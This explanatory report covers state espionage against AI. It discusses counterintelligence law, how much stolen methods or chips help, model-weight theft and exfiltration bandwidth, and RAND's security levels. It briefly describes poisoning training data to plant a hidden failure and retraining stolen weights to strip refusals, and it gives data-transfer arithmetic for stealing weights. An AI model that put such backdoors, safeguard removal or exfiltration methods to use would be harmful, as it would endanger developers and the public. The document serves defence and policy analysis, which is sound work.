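# Espionage Against AI: Why Models, Data, Computing and Sensors Are Targets, and Which a State Would Want Most

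## What counterintelligence is and what an AI system consists of

Espionage against artificial intelligence (AI) means secretly taking, for a foreign state's benefit, what developers need to build and run AI systems. Its targets include finished models, the data and methods used to make them, the chips that run them and the know-how of the engineers who put these together. Companies own most of these things, but a foreign government can also get many of them lawfully, by buying them, reading published work or hiring people who have the knowledge.

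### Counterintelligence

Officials whose job is to stop such theft call their work counterintelligence. *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the main presidential order on US intelligence agencies, defines the term in its 2008 version as "information gathered and activities conducted to identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" espionage, sabotage, assassination and other intelligence activities on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or persons, along with international terrorism. Because it includes deceiving and exploiting, counterintelligence goes well beyond guarding. For example, an agency that finds a spy may turn him into a double agent and use him against the service that sent him.

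The definition also covers acts other than theft. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he wrote after serving as the FBI's general counsel, Jim Baker (2018) expected nations to try to steal and corrupt each other's AI. A saboteur who adds false examples to a system's training data may cause it to pass its owner's tests but fail in the one situation the saboteur cares about. Baker observes that a spy does best when the victim never finds out that anything happened. Such tampering suits that aim because nothing goes missing.

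Inside the United States, the FBI leads this work, and its stated goals include protecting advanced technologies. Agents can arrest a suspect, but Baker lists other ways to thwart a foreign service: expelling its diplomats, recruiting its sources, exposing an operation in public, or briefing a company that has become a target. He adds that officials can succeed without anyone going to prison. Court cases, which outsiders rely on heavily, are therefore a partial and probably unrepresentative record of AI espionage.

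The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), a coordinating office under the Director of National Intelligence, was partly responsible for warning companies. In an interview for Marketplace's *U.S. officials warn tech companies of foreign threats in five key areas* (2021), the NCSC's Michael Orlando named the technologies he thought the country must not lose: AI, quantum information systems, biotechnology, semiconductors and autonomous systems. Semiconductors and autonomous systems are also parts of AI systems. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) later reported a reorganisation plan that would reduce or close the NCSC.

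### The parts of an AI system

Baker approached AI as a lawyer who wanted to know what needed protecting. He says an AI machine consists of hardware, above all very fast processors; software, from the operating system to the algorithms that do the cognitive work; input and output devices, meaning sensors that take in sights and sounds and robotics for walking, driving or flying; and data that the machine stores, analyses and learns from. To these he adds two things outside the machine, a great deal of money and people with rare talent. He calls the whole an ecosystem and wants officials to consider its linked parts together.

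The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress mandated, included a similar list in its 2021 final report. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* describes a "stack" of talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. The NCSC quoted the one-sentence version from the report's introduction in a fact sheet that year, so this list is the closest to an official American one.

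Both lists include people, data, hardware and algorithms. Baker lists sensors and robots separately, whereas the commission mentions sensors only as devices that the hardware layer connects. The commission puts talent first, calling it "the most essential requirement", because people create and manage everything else. In its list, applications are the programs that make a system's answers useful for a particular task, and integration is the work of joining the other elements to existing data flows, old equipment and testing procedures. The commission thought that organisations had habitually underestimated integration. A thief cannot carry that work off in a file, because somebody has to do it again in each new place.

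Neither list has a separate entry for a model's weights, the numbers a system acquires in training. This is probably because, when the lists were written, a single general-purpose model, very expensive to train and small enough to copy, was not yet the obvious target. Baker was writing about narrow systems that recognised faces or transcribed speech, and in 2021 the commission still described machine-learning systems as good at narrow tasks and poor at related ones.

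### How a model is trained and run

Early AI systems, as NSCAI recounts, ran largely on knowledge that people wrote by hand as rules. The value of such a system lies in its rules, which an expert can read. Most current systems learn from examples instead, so much of what is worth stealing in them is numbers that no person chose and that are hard to interpret.

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Software turns a text or an image into numbers, and the function combines those numbers with the weights, mostly by multiplying and adding. Software then turns the result into a word, a label or a steering command. Changing the weights makes the same function behave differently.

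Training is the search for good weights. Developers usually start from random values. They show the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and measure how far its guess is from the right answer. Then they calculate how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower that error, and move each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. One step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − *η*·(∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and *η* is a small step size. If a weight is 0.50, the rate is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.48. A training run updates all the weights at once and repeats this step over an enormous number of examples. Developers of language models then do further rounds of training, using examples of good answers or tasks whose results a person or a program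 can score.

Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. The computer loads them and does the multiplying and adding once for each new piece of output. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers and software therefore has a working model without paying to train it.

A model can learn only the patterns that its training data contains. In 2021 the commission stressed data that people had labelled and curated. Today's language models train mostly on unlabelled text at first, and human-made examples matter more in later rounds. Choosing and cleaning either kind of data takes skill and money, so a collection can be valuable even if every item in it is public.

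An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Training a large model takes more arithmetic than a single chip could finish in a useful time, so developers split the work across thousands of chips connected by fast networks. In the field, "compute" means the amount of arithmetic available for training or running models.

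A sensor turns something physical into numbers. Cameras do this with light and microphones with sound, while lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A self-driving car needs sensors at every moment to detect what is around it, and their recordings can help train the next version of its software.

### Theft, economic espionage and lawful acquisition

Weights, data, algorithms, and the designs of chips and sensors are all information, so a thief can copy them without taking them away from their owner. American law can protect such information as a trade secret. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, almost any business, scientific or technical information qualifies if it meets two conditions. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not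 know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

The measures need not be extreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) cites a case over Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines, in which an appeals court held that a jury could accept a fence, a security checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs as reasonable. Goodyear did not have to keep the machines secret from its own employees and suppliers, who needed them for their work.

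The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the crimes of economic espionage (section 1831 of Title 18) and theft of trade secrets (section 1832). Both cover stealing, unauthorised copying and knowingly receiving stolen secrets, as well as attempts and conspiracies.

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | A foreign government, or an entity or agent tied to one | Anyone other than the owner |
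| Kind of benefit | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | No intent needed | The thief must intend it or know of it |
| Link to commerce | None needed | A product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Longest prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Usual top fine for a person | $5 million | $250,000 |

The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision raises the maximum fine for an organisation to $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the thief avoided, which may make up most of the value of an AI secret.

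Section 1831 applies only when prosecutors can prove that the defendant intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government, its agent, or an entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, manages or dominates. Without that proof, an engineer who sells designs to an independent foreign company has committed only the ordinary offence, under section 1832. The executive order defines counterintelligence more broadly, to cover foreign organisations and persons with no government backing. FBI counterintelligence officers may therefore pursue a case that ends in a section 1832 charge, so the charge alone is a poor guide to whether a state was involved.

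In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), an appeals court read the commerce requirement in the older wording of section 1832 as covering only secrets about products that someone sold or meant to sell. That reading could have excluded much of an AI developer's most valuable code, which is used only internally. Congress responded to the ruling by extending the section to any product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce, wording that is much easier to apply to internal tools.

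A rival may still reach the same knowledge honestly. The U.S. Code counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage as improper means of acquiring a secret, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. An archived manual for prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *1136. Defenses*, makes the same distinction for criminal cases, based on the Act's legislative history. A company may buy a competitor's product, take it apart and work out how it was made. But a thief cannot defend himself by arguing that he *could* have done the same, because the outcome depends on the means he actually used.

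Hiring is harder to classify. A foreign laboratory may offer an American engineer a better salary, and she is free to take everything she has learnt about doing the job well, but not her employer's secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department holds that even memorising a secret can count as taking it, though people remain free to profit from knowledge and skill they developed lawfully. In practice the same person may remember both, and the department advises looking for tangible evidence of copying, such as a downloaded file, which is far easier to show to a jury than a memory.

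Buying chips, investing in a start-up and reading published research are likewise not theft. A government that wants to prevent them needs different tools, such as export controls, which limit what sellers may send abroad, and screening of foreign investments. NSCAI (2021) proposed modernising both. Smuggling chips past export controls is illegal, but it is usually not theft, because the smuggler has paid for them.

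### Assets in private hands

A government decides which of its own information is secret and who may see it, but it has little of that control over AI. Companies train the leading models, employ the people who know how to do it, and own or rent the computers. According to Global Security Review's *The Role of Counterintelligence in Protecting Economic and Corporate Interests*, most sensitive intellectual property is in the private sector, while government has the legal powers and the worldwide view of foreign intelligence services. Executive Order 12333 offers little help, since its section on goals calls for agencies to consider the needs of private entities only "as appropriate".

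Companies are not well placed to fill the gap. ODNI's *Insider Threat*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says that the private sector alone lacks the resources and expertise to stop foreign theft, and that counterintelligence is not a typical corporate function. A firm that spends on counterintelligence bears the whole expense, but part of the benefit goes to the rest of the country, which is a reason to expect firms to spend less than a government would like. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that technology companies had significantly fewer federal safeguards than other industries, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. That is a campaigner's judgement, but the same article describes the kind of incident she has in mind. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege,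 had hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room.

Secrecy also conflicts with how AI companies work. They earn money by letting strangers use their models, and their engineers move between rivals. Many of the underlying ideas come from universities, where researchers are expected to publish. NSCAI counted free commerce and open research among America's systemic strengths and worried about protections that would hinder them. Baker added that domestic counterintelligence relies on surveillance, searches and undercover work, which all affect the rights of the people it is meant to protect. He thought officials would have to set priorities because they face too many adversaries and have too much to defend, and he suggested that they start by mapping the assets that matter most.

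## How the parts of an AI system depend on one another

### Baker's linkage argument

In the second part of his essay, Baker wrote that AI, advanced computers, sensors and robotics are "linked in ways that make them highly lucrative targets". Faster computers let an AI system process more data in the same time. Cars and drones rely on sensors and AI together. Algorithms learn from data, and Baker understood that even fairly crude ones can do very well with enough of it. He concluded that a foreign state would try to steal all of these things and would also target the experts in them.

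The parts do depend on one another, but that alone does not make each one lucrative. If several parts work only together, one part alone may be worth very little, even though the full set is worth a great deal. A thief can use a stolen engine if he has a car that needs one, but otherwise he can only sell it. Baker's conclusion therefore follows only if the thief already has the other parts or can use more of one part to make up for having less of another. Baker did not discuss this condition, but researchers who measure AI progress have since published figures that help to test it.

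### From sensors to data and back

The links are easiest to see in a self-driving car. Cameras and lidar on the cars record streets, traffic and pedestrians. Engineers select the useful recordings, especially those of rare situations, and use a large cluster of AI chips to train a driving model on them. Once installed, the new model lets the cars drive in more places, where their sensors record new situations for the next round of training. Baker described the same effect for data in general: the more an algorithm learns, the better it becomes at analysing more data.

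A thief who steals one part of this cycle still depends on other parts. If he takes the recordings, he still needs chips to train on them and cars whose sensors record the road in much the same way. If he takes a sensor design, he must build the sensors and put many of them on the road before he has any recordings. If he takes a driving model, he doesn't have to train one, but it starts becoming outdated immediately because the owner's cars are already recording material for its successor.

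How much a theft at one point in the cycle helps the rest depends on the strength of every link. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a loop has three links, each with an elasticity of one half, a 1 per cent improvement at one point produces a further improvement there of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13 per cent. If any link has an elasticity of zero, there is no further improvement, however strong the other links are. A state with good cars and plenty of recordings but no chips to train on is in roughly that position.

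Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea to AI research, where better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. They ask when this loop would keep speeding up without extra people or chips. They roughly estimate that this would happen if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models, raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16-point rise in the index since early 2025, that comes to about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high. They also expect the percentage to be rising, and they stress how uncertain the calculation is. For now, though, it suggests that one stolen improvement would give a thief a limited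 boost, not a lead that kept growing by itself.

Their model includes another feedback loop, in which more capable systems bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which make the next systems more capable. A company that steals a part but cannot sell the resulting product does not benefit from this loop. A state depends less on this revenue because it can pay for chips with taxes.

### How better methods can make up for fewer chips

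Theft of a single part looks most attractive when the parts can replace one another. Methods and chips can do so to some extent. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, a developer who adopts it is as well off as one who kept the old method and bought twice the computing. Researchers express this as effective compute:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Here *C* is physical compute, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and *A* is the efficiency of the methods. Each floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication. Doubling either *C* or *A* doubles *E*.

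If methods improve by a factor *g* every year, a developer whose methods are *t* years behind can multiply its effective compute by *g*^*t* by stealing the newer ones. The gap exists only because leading developers keep some methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes in its forecast that everyone benefits from new methods, but warns that secrecy could considerably slow developers with small budgets. Theft would let those developers recover some of the progress they lose to secrecy.

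Estimates of *g* vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, amount of training data and year of publication, with the year capturing whatever size and data cannot explain. They found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* roughly 3. Their 95 per cent interval, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a *g* between 1.8 and 6.3.

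*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into one scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. It used three families of Llama models, each trained by a single recipe at several sizes, to measure how far compute alone raises capability. It attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods, and estimated that gain at about sixfold a year. The estimate varied widely with the family used. Two families implied a gain of four or five times a year and the third implied 20. The full range ran from 1 to 50, and a factor of 1 would mean that methods were not improving, so a stolen lead in them would be worth nothing.

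The two central figures probably differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the initial training on text, while the later one includes recent models that gained a lot from them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole process of making a model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

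The table shows what these figures would mean for a thief. The last column gives ln 10 ÷ ln *g*, the value of *t* at which *g*^*t* equals 10.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Source of the figure | Effect on *E* of stealing methods four months ahead | Lead in methods worth ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.4 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.8 times | 1.3 years |
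| 10 | Highest figure in Cunningham and colleagues | 2.2 times | 1 year |
| 60 | Top of the range in *The Closing Window* | 3.9 times | 7 months |

A state with a tenth of the leader's compute would thus need to steal about 2.1 years of progress to make up the difference if *g* is 3, or 1.3 years if it is 6. But the leader already uses the stolen methods, so the theft would only bring the state level with a developer that has ten times its chips and still uses the state's old methods. Once the state and the leader use the same methods, their effective compute differs by exactly the ratio of their chips. If the state's methods were four months behind, its effective compute was smaller than the leader's by a factor of about 14 (if *g* is 3) or 18 (if *g* is 6) before the theft, and it is still smaller by a factor of 10 afterward.

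A thief with all of the leader's methods and a tenth of the chips could train roughly what the leader trained eight to ten months earlier, provided that methods work as well on a small budget as on a large one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the leader's runs grow at that pace and methods improve threefold a year, the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about ten months. If methods improve sixfold a year, it takes about eight months.

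The estimates also attribute to methods some progress that comes from data. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they could not distinguish better training data from better use of the same data. Cunningham and colleagues mention the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, through better filtering and more expensive examples. Even if he is only partly right, a thief who copies the training code but not the data will get noticeably less than *g*^*t*.

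### When the scarcest part sets the limit

The formula *E* = *C* × *A* can overstate what a thief gains from stolen methods, because it implies that better methods multiply anyone's results by the same amount. In many production processes, the scarcest input limits output. A baker with flour for ten loaves but yeast for two can make only two, and more flour does not help him. Cunningham and colleagues name several inputs that could limit AI in this way: training compute, data, human researchers, and the chips on which researchers run experiments. By one estimate they cite, OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A thief who steals finished methods avoids many of those experiments, but he still needs his own chips to adapt the methods and find the next ones.

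A milder limit applies when a method improves only one stage of the work. Suppose training a model takes two stages, each using 50 units of compute, and a stolen technique cuts one stage to 5 units. The total falls from 100 units to 55, so the thief's overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8, not ten. Even a technique that eliminated that stage's compute could only double overall efficiency.

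To show how hard the limit can bite, Cunningham and colleagues write down a deliberately extreme case. With the symbols used above, it is:

*E* = min(*A*, *C*) × *C*

The term min(*A*, *C*) is the smaller of the two, measured in suitable units, so better methods help only as long as there are enough chips to use them. Suppose a leader has *C* = 10 and *A* = 10, which gives it an effective compute of 100, and two other states have old methods, with *A* = 1. The first has as many chips as the leader, so its effective compute is 1 × 10 = 10. Stealing the leader's methods raises this to 100. The second has a tenth as many chips and an effective compute of 1. Stealing the same methods leaves it at 1, because it has too few chips to benefit from them. Under the simple formula, both states would have gained tenfold.

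### Whether new methods work on a small budget

Which formula is more accurate depends on whether new methods save as much compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to test this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the sources of that gain.

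Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without well-known improvements, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times more efficient than the baseline, an older type of network, which was well below the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Improvements evidently overlap, so a stolen technique may add little for a developer who already has something similar. Even after the researchers allowed for improvements they had not tested, their estimate of the total efficiency gain at small scale stayed under 100 times.

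Gundlach and colleagues then compared the older network with the transformer at several sizes. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and most language models now use it. Its advantage grew with scale. It needed about eight times less compute than the older network to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Measured logarithmically, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The benefit of both changes depends on scale. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from new algorithms than those with small budgets.

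This makes stolen methods less valuable to a state with few chips. Cunningham and colleagues derive from this research an improvement rate of only 1.5 times a year at small scale. At that rate, a four-month lead would multiply effective compute by 1.14, and making up for a tenfold shortage of chips would take 5.7 years of stolen progress.

A state with a tenth of the leader's chips is not small in this sense, however. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a tenth of that is still several hundred times the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their trend. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly the benefit shrinks with less compute. In their trend, the transformer's advantage over the older network grows by 63 per cent a year while training budgets grow 4.1 times a year, so the advantage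 rises roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. A developer with a tenth of the compute would then get an advantage about 2.2 times smaller, and one with a thousandth an advantage about 11 times smaller. Only the developer with a thousandth comes anywhere near the extreme formula.

Cunningham and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say that Gundlach's team showed "conclusively" that the simple formula is wrong. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the figures for 2023 come from extending a line far beyond the measurements. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to the slope of that line and that better settings might have improved the older network. Their study also stops at 2023. Both big changes they identify were public, so no state had to steal them, and nobody outside the leading companies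 can say whether the methods those companies now keep secret behave in the same way.

Other evidence points in the same direction. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that recent innovations might bring little or no gain at much smaller scales, and they noted that no pair of models in their data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. The 2025 estimate of 6 times a year assumes that scale makes no difference, because the researchers had too little data to check. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the pattern may arise because developers with growing budgets have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well with large budgets and little incentive to look for others. If so, stolen methods will suit the victim's circumstances, and a state with few chips may do better by developing its own methods that need less computing power.

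### What one part is worth to different states

Because the parts depend on one another, a stolen part is worth more to a state that already holds the others than to one that does not. Even under the simple formula, methods that are 1.4 times more efficient give a state with 100 units of compute the equivalent of 40 more units, and a state with 10 units the equivalent of 4 more. If the benefit also grows with scale, the gap is wider.

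Baker's claim that every part is a lucrative target therefore fits a large, technically advanced adversary much better than a small one. He pointed out that China, the adversary he had most in mind, can collect enormous amounts of data from its own population. That data makes algorithms and chips more valuable to China. More data of the same kind would add less, though Baker thought that China also wanted American data to understand Americans. A finished model depends less on the other parts, because a thief who has its weights needs only enough chips to run it.

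A state that lacks chips today may still steal methods in the hope of getting chips later. In the extreme case above, the state that gained nothing from its theft would go from 1 to 100 if it then obtained as many chips as the leader. Without the stolen methods, the same chips would take it only to 10. But the state cannot wait long for chips, because methods lose their value as published research catches up with them. Anything that delays its access to chips, such as an export control, therefore also reduces what it gains from the stolen methods.

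## Model weights

A finished model's weights depend less on the rest of an AI system than anything else a spy could take, because they are already the product of the data, the methods and months of computation on thousands of chips. A thief can copy them without removing the original, so the owner can't detect the theft by noticing a missing file.

### A whole training effort in one file

The policy research organisation RAND focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because a rival who copies them no longer has to assemble everything needed to train a model. The rival needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is the arrangement of layers through which the numbers pass. RAND thinks the rival might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

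Running a model is also far cheaper than training it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. For the price of training GPT-4, a thief could produce more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. Training has since become much more expensive. In December 2026 the Greek news site Protothema put the investment behind the most powerful models at billions of dollars. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) adds that for many companies the trained model is the entire product, so a competitor with a copy could wipe out the developer's advantage.

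The same concentration helps the defender, who knows what to guard. Weights are a very large file that almost nobody needs to read. Most employees and all ordinary customers need only the model's answers, so a developer can put the file behind an interface that returns only those. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. Much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers. RAND concluded that weights were easier to secure than architecture or data. Its later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), contrasts weights with unpublished methods, which are scattered across code, messages and people's memories, and some of which can be given away in a brief conversation.

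Developers cannot keep the weights offline because they earn money by answering customers' questions at all hours. Each answer requires a computer that holds the weights and has some connection to the outside world.

### Why defenders limit outgoing traffic

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, since a byte is eight bits. Dividing that by the speed of a network connection in bits per second gives the time a thief needs to send the file over it.

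| Speed available to the thief | Time to send 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 99% |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 91% |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 39% |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | Less than 0.01% |

The last column uses a simple detection model from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the intruder each day. A theft that takes *T* days then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table sets *p* at 5 per cent purely for illustration. Monitoring this weak would still nearly always catch a thief who needs six months, but a thief who needs only an afternoon may escape even excellent monitoring.

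A developer whose customers mainly want text can set a tight limit on outgoing data, because text takes up very little space. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages a day, with 500 words on each. At about six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes. A million such users would receive 30 gigabytes a day, an average of only 2.8 megabits a second, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would leave room for busy hours. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 18.5 days to copy the weights, and customers would complain long before then. If he used only a tenth of it to avoid notice, he would need 185 days.

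The limit has to rise as a service grows. A hundred million users would need an average of 280 megabits a second, enough to send the whole file of weights in 16 hours. A large developer is therefore better protected by a separate limit on each group of machines that holds a copy of the weights than by one limit for the whole company. Images, speech and video also take up far more space than text, so each product that sends them adds traffic in which a thief could hide the weights.

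RAND recommends that hardware enforce the limit once a developer has to worry about capable states. An intruder who controls a server's software can switch off a software limit, but he can't make a physically slow device send data faster. Neither kind of limit stops an insider from walking out with a portable drive, which can easily hold 2 terabytes, so RAND's recommendations for the same level include a ban on devices near the machines that store the weights.

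Brown and colleagues also find that compressing weights before sending them can make theft considerably faster. As defences, they consider making weights harder to compress, making them harder for an intruder to find, and adding forensic watermarks that would identify a stolen copy.

### What the thief can do with the weights

A company that sells access to a model can watch for dangerous requests, block them and close the customer's account, but it can do none of this when a thief runs a stolen copy on his own machines. The company may also have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but the thief can train it further until it stops refusing.

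Having a model's weights lets an intelligence service use the model in secret. When its officers use a foreign company's model over the internet, the company can read their questions. If they run the model on their own machines, they can give it classified material. They can also study the model that their adversary's companies and agencies rely on, and test it privately for inputs that make it fail.

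To do any of this, a thief needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so 2 terabytes of weights would fill 25 of them, and the intermediate results of each calculation would require more. Many governments and companies could obtain that number. The thief would need additional chips to run the model more heavily.

A model with a trillion weights performs about 2 trillion operations for every token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. By a rough calculation, if an agency has 1,000 analysts who each receive 5,000 words a day, one H100 working at 30 per cent of its peak speed could do each day's arithmetic in about half a day, so the agency needs the 25 chips only for their memory. A government would need about 50,000 chips to give 100 million citizens the same service. Models that use only some of their weights for each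 token need fewer chips, and models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer need many more.

Stolen model weights can serve a spy agency almost as well as they serve their owner, but they cannot serve a whole national economy unless the state also has a large stock of AI chips. Jain and colleagues say that a competitor could reuse stolen weights at negligible marginal cost. That is fair if they mean the cost of another copy, but each additional user still uses chip time.

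The thief also lacks what he needs to build the next model. The weights contain no record of which training examples the developer chose, in what order it used them or which experiments failed. He can adapt the stolen model to new tasks or train a smaller model on its answers, although a customer can do the latter without stealing anything. When the developer releases a successor, the thief has to break in again or fall behind.

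### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that holds, a thief who steals a closed model on the day of its release could download a comparable one for free about four months later. Anyone with the weights of either model could train away its safeguards.

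Leading developers' effective compute grows by a factor of roughly 15 to 30 a year, depending on how fast methods improve. Over four months, that is a factor of about 2.5 to 3, so a stolen model would have been built with that many times the effective compute of the best free alternative. It would be clearly better, but the free model would do much of the same work.

He also loses part of the four months to the theft. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer takes 18.5 days. If his engineers need another month to get the model working well on their own machines, about 73 of the original 122 days remain. Below about 1.5 megabits a second, the transfer takes longer than the four months, and he would do better to wait. A strict limit on traffic can make a theft pointless even if nobody detects it.

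This estimate could be too low. Four months is an average across general tests, and open-weight models may be further behind in a specialised skill that a state cares about, such as finding flaws in software. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so a state that stole the weights three months before release would have a seven-month lead over open-weight models. The lead could last much longer if developers of open-weight models stopped publishing their best work.

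Some uses of a stolen model need only a short lead, such as breaking encryption, which was a concern in December 2026. According to Protothema, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though American officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a stolen model helped a service decrypt those messages, the service would still have the secrets after the model was out of date. A state that wants a general assistant for its offices has much less reason to risk a theft for a four-month lead.

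### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by how capable an attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard or a set of rules to comply with. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to set out detailed requirements for the top level.

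| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, access logs, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
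| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Thiergart and colleagues: buildings and hardware that developers must plan years ahead |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacking state makes. In RAND's description, SL4 covers operations that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the few targets for which such a state would assign dedicated teams and develop new techniques. A developer at SL4 is therefore safe from a foreign state only as long as that state considers other targets more important. If AI becomes as important to governments as RAND expects, the weights of the leading models would justify the larger effort.

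RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 specialists, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security officials. It listed 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. The specialists helped score how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the attacks were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for leading states. Some of the simplest are available to almost anyone. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

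The estimates for the lower levels are better supported than those for the upper ones, because the specialists largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do. They disagreed much more about leading states, especially about their stocks of undiscovered software flaws and their ability to read signals that leak from equipment. RAND thought its estimates were more likely to understate the threat than to overstate it, because the most advanced attacks are the least likely to become public. It also assumed that the spies came from abroad. A company whose own government is willing to break into its offices will find its weights much harder to protect.

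RAND made only minor changes to the report itself, in June 2024. It extended the approach in July 2026, when *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed five separate levels for unpublished methods. In May 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published the first version of their SL5 standard, which concentrates on requirements with long lead times, such as building facilities and buying hardware. A developer can change its password rules in a week, but if it builds a data centre without the right walls, cabling and chips, it may have to wait for the next one to reach SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach that level and argues that AI models will themselves make less skilled attackers more dangerous.

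### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its request for comment, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

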